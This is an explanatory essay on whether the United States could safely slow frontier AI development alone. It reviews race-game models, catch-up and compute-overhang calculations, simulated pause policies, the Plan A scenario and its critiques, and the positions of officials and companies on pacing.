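An American slowdown might also slow Chinese developers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. No other government could slow AI development in both leading countries by restricting only its own developers.

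## Models and scenarios of a slowdown by one country

Opponents of an American slowdown argue that it would hand the lead in AI to China, which might take fewer precautions. Vice President JD Vance has warned that Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if the country paused to work on safety. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning imperfect control over what AI systems try to do. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026), by the law professors Arbel and Tokson, quotes both statements and argues against this view.

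The argument against a US slowdown holds only if China would overtake the United States during the slowdown, and if that would be worse than the accidents that faster development makes more likely. Game theorists have mostly studied how rivals weigh those two dangers. Newer work estimates how long a leader could wait before its rival overtook it.

### When racing pays

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows how competition can erode safety. Each team has a capability level and chooses a precaution level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precaution wins, and the chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's precaution. Suppose one team leads by 0.3 in capability and its rival takes no precautions. The leader wins only if it keeps its precaution below 0.3, which leaves at least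 a 70% chance of disaster. In the model, the danger grows with the number of teams, how much they hate losing to each other, and how much they know about each other's progress.

In that model, a team that hates its rival enough considers losing as bad as a disaster. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a disaster can be far worse than losing. Two states compete to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost everything. Each state either races, accepting a 15% chance of disaster if it wins, or pauses to make its system safe. A safe win is worth 1, and a disaster costs both states C. The loser of a safe race gets 1 minus W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.

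If two equally capable states with W = 1 both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. If the states are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, one that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time. Racing is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C), which is more than 0.5 only if C is below about 1.6. A state whose rival is racing has a stronger reason to race, and pauses only if C is above about 8.9. If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, both states pausing and both states racing are stable outcomes, and which one they reach depends on how much they trust each other.

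The table applies Roussel and colleagues' formulas to two equal states.

| Case | A state pauses if its rival pauses when C is above | A state pauses even if its rival races when C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7), little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

A pause by one state can also be rational. Suppose W = 1, uncertainty is small, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both states behaved alike. By the same formulas, the leader prefers to pause even against a racing rival once C is above about 1.4, while the follower keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. If C is 2, the leader pauses alone, accepting a drop in its chance of winning from 88% to 62% in return for a lower risk of disaster.

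These results show that racing is not always in a state's interest, but they depend on a loss that nobody can measure. A state that "pauses" in this model can still win, so a pause is closer to careful development than to a halt. The model therefore understates how much the leader would lose by stopping completely.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see a loss of control over AI as harmful. They cite public warnings by researchers, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries founded in 2023 and 2024. More recent signs from Washington suggest the opposite. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that President Trump proclaims that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

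### How long a leader can stop

How much a leading country loses by stopping depends on two measures of its advantage. The raw lead is how many months ago the leader was where its rival is now. Catch-up time is how many months the rival would need to match the leader if the leader stopped. Lifland and colleagues put the American raw lead over China at four to eight months, which fits the measured gap in public models, but they estimate the catch-up time at about a year. The catch-up time is longer because the rival would have nothing new to distill or copy once the leader stopped.

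The economist Li Gan turned this idea into a formula, in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). The follower advances through its own research at speed a. It also gains from diffusion, the leader's published, copied or leaked advances, which closes a fixed share δ of the capability gap G each month:

follower's speed = a + δ × G

While the leader keeps moving and the follower keeps pace, the gap stays the same, so the raw lead is the gap divided by the follower's speed. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks, and the gains from diffusion shrink with it. If u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops (u = δG/a), then:

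catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

catch-up time ÷ raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Suppose the follower gains 1 point of capability a month from its own research and 3.9 from diffusion, and trails by 29.4 points, which is six months of progress at its combined rate of 4.9 points a month. With u at 3.9, the ratio is 4.9 × 1.59 / 3.9, or about 2, so this six-month raw lead gives the leader 12 months.

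| Months after the leader stops | Gap in points | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.4 | 1 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 9.1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 3.7 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months. It closes the rest over the next six, mostly through its own research.

Gan took the raw lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and solved for the value of u that connects them, so the calculation is not independent evidence for the 12 months. For that estimate to be right, about 80% of the follower's progress must come from diffusion if the lead is six months, 94% if it is four months, and 58% if it is eight months. Nobody has measured the real share for China.

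### Chips and the room for restraint

Gan's full model adds growing compute and AI systems that speed up research. At the same capability, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of compute, so 1.7% of the leader's compute would give the same pace.

China probably has more than that. The estimates of chip stocks and sales give it between about an eleventh and a seventh of American compute. Interpolating between Gan's cases gives a catch-up time of about eight or nine months for a follower with that much compute and a six-month lag. A follower with the same lag and as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months, which is less than the lag because it would repeat the leader's last six months of work with more chips than the leader had at the time.

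The compute advantage that lets American developers move faster also lets them pause for longer without losing the lead, so chip controls affect how much the United States can slow down. In Gan's scenario, the leader can pause for over seven months longer if the follower has very little compute than if it has as much as the leader. If Washington sold China enough chips to close the compute gap, an American slowdown would become much riskier.

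Tightening existing controls has a smaller effect. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, which would take a 44% cut in its compute under the square-root rule, lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9 months. A government that wants room to slow down therefore has as much reason to protect its companies' models from theft and distillation as to restrict chips. Gan did not model what either measure would cost or whether it would work.

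A leader can also slow down without stopping. It keeps some lead as long as it uses at least as much compute for research as the follower does. In Gan's calibration, this takes only about 0.9% of the leader's compute, compared with the 50% it uses for research at full speed. If the follower had a seventh of the leader's compute and used half of it for research, the leader would need to use about 7%. One of Lifland and colleagues' proposals would require companies to use 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. They expect some of the safety research to improve capabilities too, but the margin over China could be small. The lead would also shrink while the leader moved more slowly than its rival.

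### What a one-sided slowdown does to risk

Lifland and colleagues also propose a temporary pause, a rule that lets companies do AI research only with models at least nine months old, and a monthly limit on the risk each company may create, as estimated by independent assessors. Gan simulated versions of these rules in a world where the foreign follower keeps racing.

The probabilities in the simulation are assumptions or results of those assumptions, not estimates of how dangerous AI is. Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe if the leader develops at full speed from the AI Futures Project, and assumed how quickly safety research reduces it. The table is useful only for comparing policies under those assumptions. Its middle column assumes that the first country to build AI better than top experts ends the danger from the other country's AI, for example by defending against it. The last column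 assumes that the follower finishes its own development and adds to the risk.

| Leader's policy while the follower races | Chance of catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | Chance if the follower carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, research compute goes to safety | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute goes to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Compute floors (5% capabilities research, 25% safety) | 41% | 86% |
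| 25% of compute for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| Research only with older models | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly limit on risk | 97% | 99% |

A one-sided pause can therefore greatly lower global risk, but only if the leader uses it for safety research and can then contain the follower's AI. Without containment, the pause barely helps. Gan's results also depend on the speed of development. If it takes 36 months instead of 18 to get from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts, the best one-sided pause leaves a 49% chance of catastrophe, compared with 87% in a race.

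Two of the rules lower the risk from the leader's own AI but raise the global risk. The monthly limit lowers the leader's risk from 75% to 65%, and the older-model rule lowers it to 68%. Both slow the leader most near the end of the period, when its systems are most capable. The follower then draws close, with equally powerful systems but less safety research. Compute floors avoid much of this by spreading the delay over the whole period.

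Lifland and colleagues prefer the monthly limit because most of the delay would come late, when smarter AI could help with safety work. Gan's model counts against the limit for the same reason. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier delay may be better if rivals can easily steal or distill American models. They would also relax the limit if China sped up, whereas Gan's version holds it fixed. The simulation is therefore good evidence against a rigid limit in a close race, but weaker evidence against one that regulators adjust.

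If both countries paused for 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 27%, hardly lower than the 29% for the leader's pause alone. But a joint pause can last longer, because a leader acting alone has to restart after 12 months to stay ahead. A joint pause of 24 months would lower the risk to 7% if the first arrival ends the danger.

### Compute that builds up during a pause

A year's pause usually delays a technology by less than a year, because companies can keep installing chips while research stops. In Gan's equations, for example, going from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts takes 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months, so after a 12-month pause a company has four times as much compute and does research twice as fast. It then finishes in 11.2 months instead of 18, so the pause delays it by about five months.

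| Length of pause | Compute at restart | Time needed after restart | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1x | 18 months | None |
| 12 months | 4x | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 16x | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 64x | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

Compute overhang cancels more than half of the delay from the one-year pause. It also makes the final stretch of development faster, which gives researchers and officials less time to react to each new system.

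Development doesn't have to speed up after a pause. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates that a company restarting a year late can progress at its originally planned pace by spending one-eighth of its compute on research instead of half. A government could therefore keep the whole 12-month delay by limiting that share after the pause, although a company racing a foreign rival would press to lift the limit. The overhang would also be smaller if companies bought fewer chips during the pause because they had no better models to sell. Gan's model instead assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the policy.

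Growing compute also makes a joint pause harder to keep. If one country cheats, the other needs to find out and restart before it loses its lead. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch up, but one that cheats after a year of compliance needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for honoring the deal, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for an open race. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating, because the expected payoff from cheating is then about 2.5 (0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0), the same as for honoring the deal. Keeping that chance at 32% costs more as the time to respond shrinks. In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, monitoring becomes too expensive for either country after about 19 months. At half the cost, it stays affordable until about month 32, when the pause would end before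 a cheating country could catch up. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the dates.

### Plan A and the objection to it

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026, the AI Futures Project recommends a much longer pause. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The two countries hold back new methods while compute grows, stop at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart five years later. Inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and companies publish their research. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Its forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, two years before the scenario's deal.

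The main technical objection is that compute would keep building up during a slowdown, creating an overhang that would speed up AI development if the slowdown ended. According to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 under the plan and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold rise in compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year could therefore take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040 (about 600 times as fast). Governments would also have a stock of published but forbidden methods that a cheat could use immediately.

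One reader replied on LessWrong to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that some steps, such as an experiment that needs a week to show its result, take time however much compute a company has. Gan's square-root rule also gives a smaller effect, because a tenfold rise in compute makes research only about three times as fast. A year of progress would then take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. Even these smaller speedups would leave governments very little time to respond.

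To deter cheating, Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its data centers in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. Forethought doubts that either country could detect cheating within days or would carry out the threat. A country that destroyed its rival's data centers would lose its own, and the cheat might already have copied its new model elsewhere. The critical post *AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts might disagree about whether a country had broken an AI agreement. A reader of Forethought thought that good enough monitoring of compute would solve most of these problems.

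Forethought leans toward the opposite plan, which would freeze the construction of chip factories and data centers and let methods improve slowly. Less compute would be available for an intelligence explosion, and governments could add more later if needed. The disadvantage is that methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. Researchers may also find it safer to get capability from large models whose reasoning they can read than from smaller ones whose reasoning they can't. In the AI Futures Project's discussion thread, one supporter estimated that heavy limits on compute could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, and a reply ranked that approach among about five plans competitive with Plan A.

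Compute overhang is a smaller problem for a slowdown by one country than for a decade-long agreement, because compute has less time to accumulate. Lifland and colleagues expect domestic pacing to gain at most about a year.

Forethought also worries that Plan A would strengthen China. Under the plan, the United States' share of the world's compute falls from about 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%, and everyone's methods are public by then. If the deal then broke down without either side destroying data centers, the United States would be in a much weaker position than if it had never signed. Forethought still thinks the plan would reduce the risk of losing control of AI by more than it would increase the risk of Chinese dominance.

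### Positions on pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but does not yet ask anyone to slow down. It argues that companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

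The signatories therefore accept part of the argument against a one-sided slowdown, since they want the tools to be international. Lifland and colleagues would have the United States act first. They argue that China might follow, that officials would learn how to run such a system, and that the United States could speed up again if China came close. Their proposal relies on American officials measuring the lead accurately and acting on it in time. Companies have recently kept some models private, which shows how difficult measuring the lead could be.

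Researchers at the Institute for Progress find good evidence that AI companies are automating more of their research, but much less evidence about how much this will speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. They propose that the government define in advance which kinds of automated research would be too risky, and encourage any company that crossed a threshold to move compute and staff toward serving customers, building applications or making AI safer. Even then, AI progress might still be much faster than today. The researchers also fear that without such a plan, public alarm could lead to cruder measures, such as a ban on data centers.

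This approach sacrifices little if the danger turns out to be small, and people who disagree about the danger may agree on a threshold. Its weakness is that officials have to notice that a company has crossed a threshold and then act while the company's progress is accelerating. The institute also wants tighter chip controls, protection against distillation and more electricity for data centers, partly to lengthen the American lead and give the government more time.

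People who want speed above all think a lead loses its purpose if the country uses it to wait. Senator Ted Cruz has said that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation", and Senator Chuck Schumer has warned that falling behind on AI would mean falling behind everywhere. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, favors actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. He would gain commercially from lighter rules and weaker foreign competitors.

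Anthropic combines parts of both positions. It argues that democracies must lead in AI and calls compute the most important ingredient of that lead, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that slowing down could buy a year or two for safety work. The two ideas fit together in Gan's model, where a larger lead allows a longer pause. Like chip controls, pacing rules could also benefit a leading company by making it harder for competitors to overtake it.

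Arbel and Tokson reject the argument for speed's assumption that a country can win the AI race. They argue that the competition has no end point, and that a country could make its lead permanent only by conquering or disabling its rival. Knowledge also spreads quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. A leader that races ahead shows its rivals what works, which helps them advance too. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads can last for decades in fields such as stealth aircraft, which depend on factories and practical know-how, but they think AI is different. They also warn that each country's attempt to win persuades the other that it must race.

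If knowledge spreads as easily as Arbel and Tokson believe, Gan's model implies that the United States has more room to slow down, because doing so would also remove most of the source of China's progress. Their case is weaker if AI soon does most AI research, because a lead of a few months could then become a much larger gap in capability, at least for a while. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, since they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power. In November, six months after their article, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. This is some evidence against them, although it doesn't show that the acceleration will continue.

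China's intentions also matter, and the evidence about them is mixed. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and warn that an American race could provoke it to start. But in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. When American companies called for pacing in September 2026, China described the idea as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. A government that saw an American slowdown as a trick would be less likely to match it.
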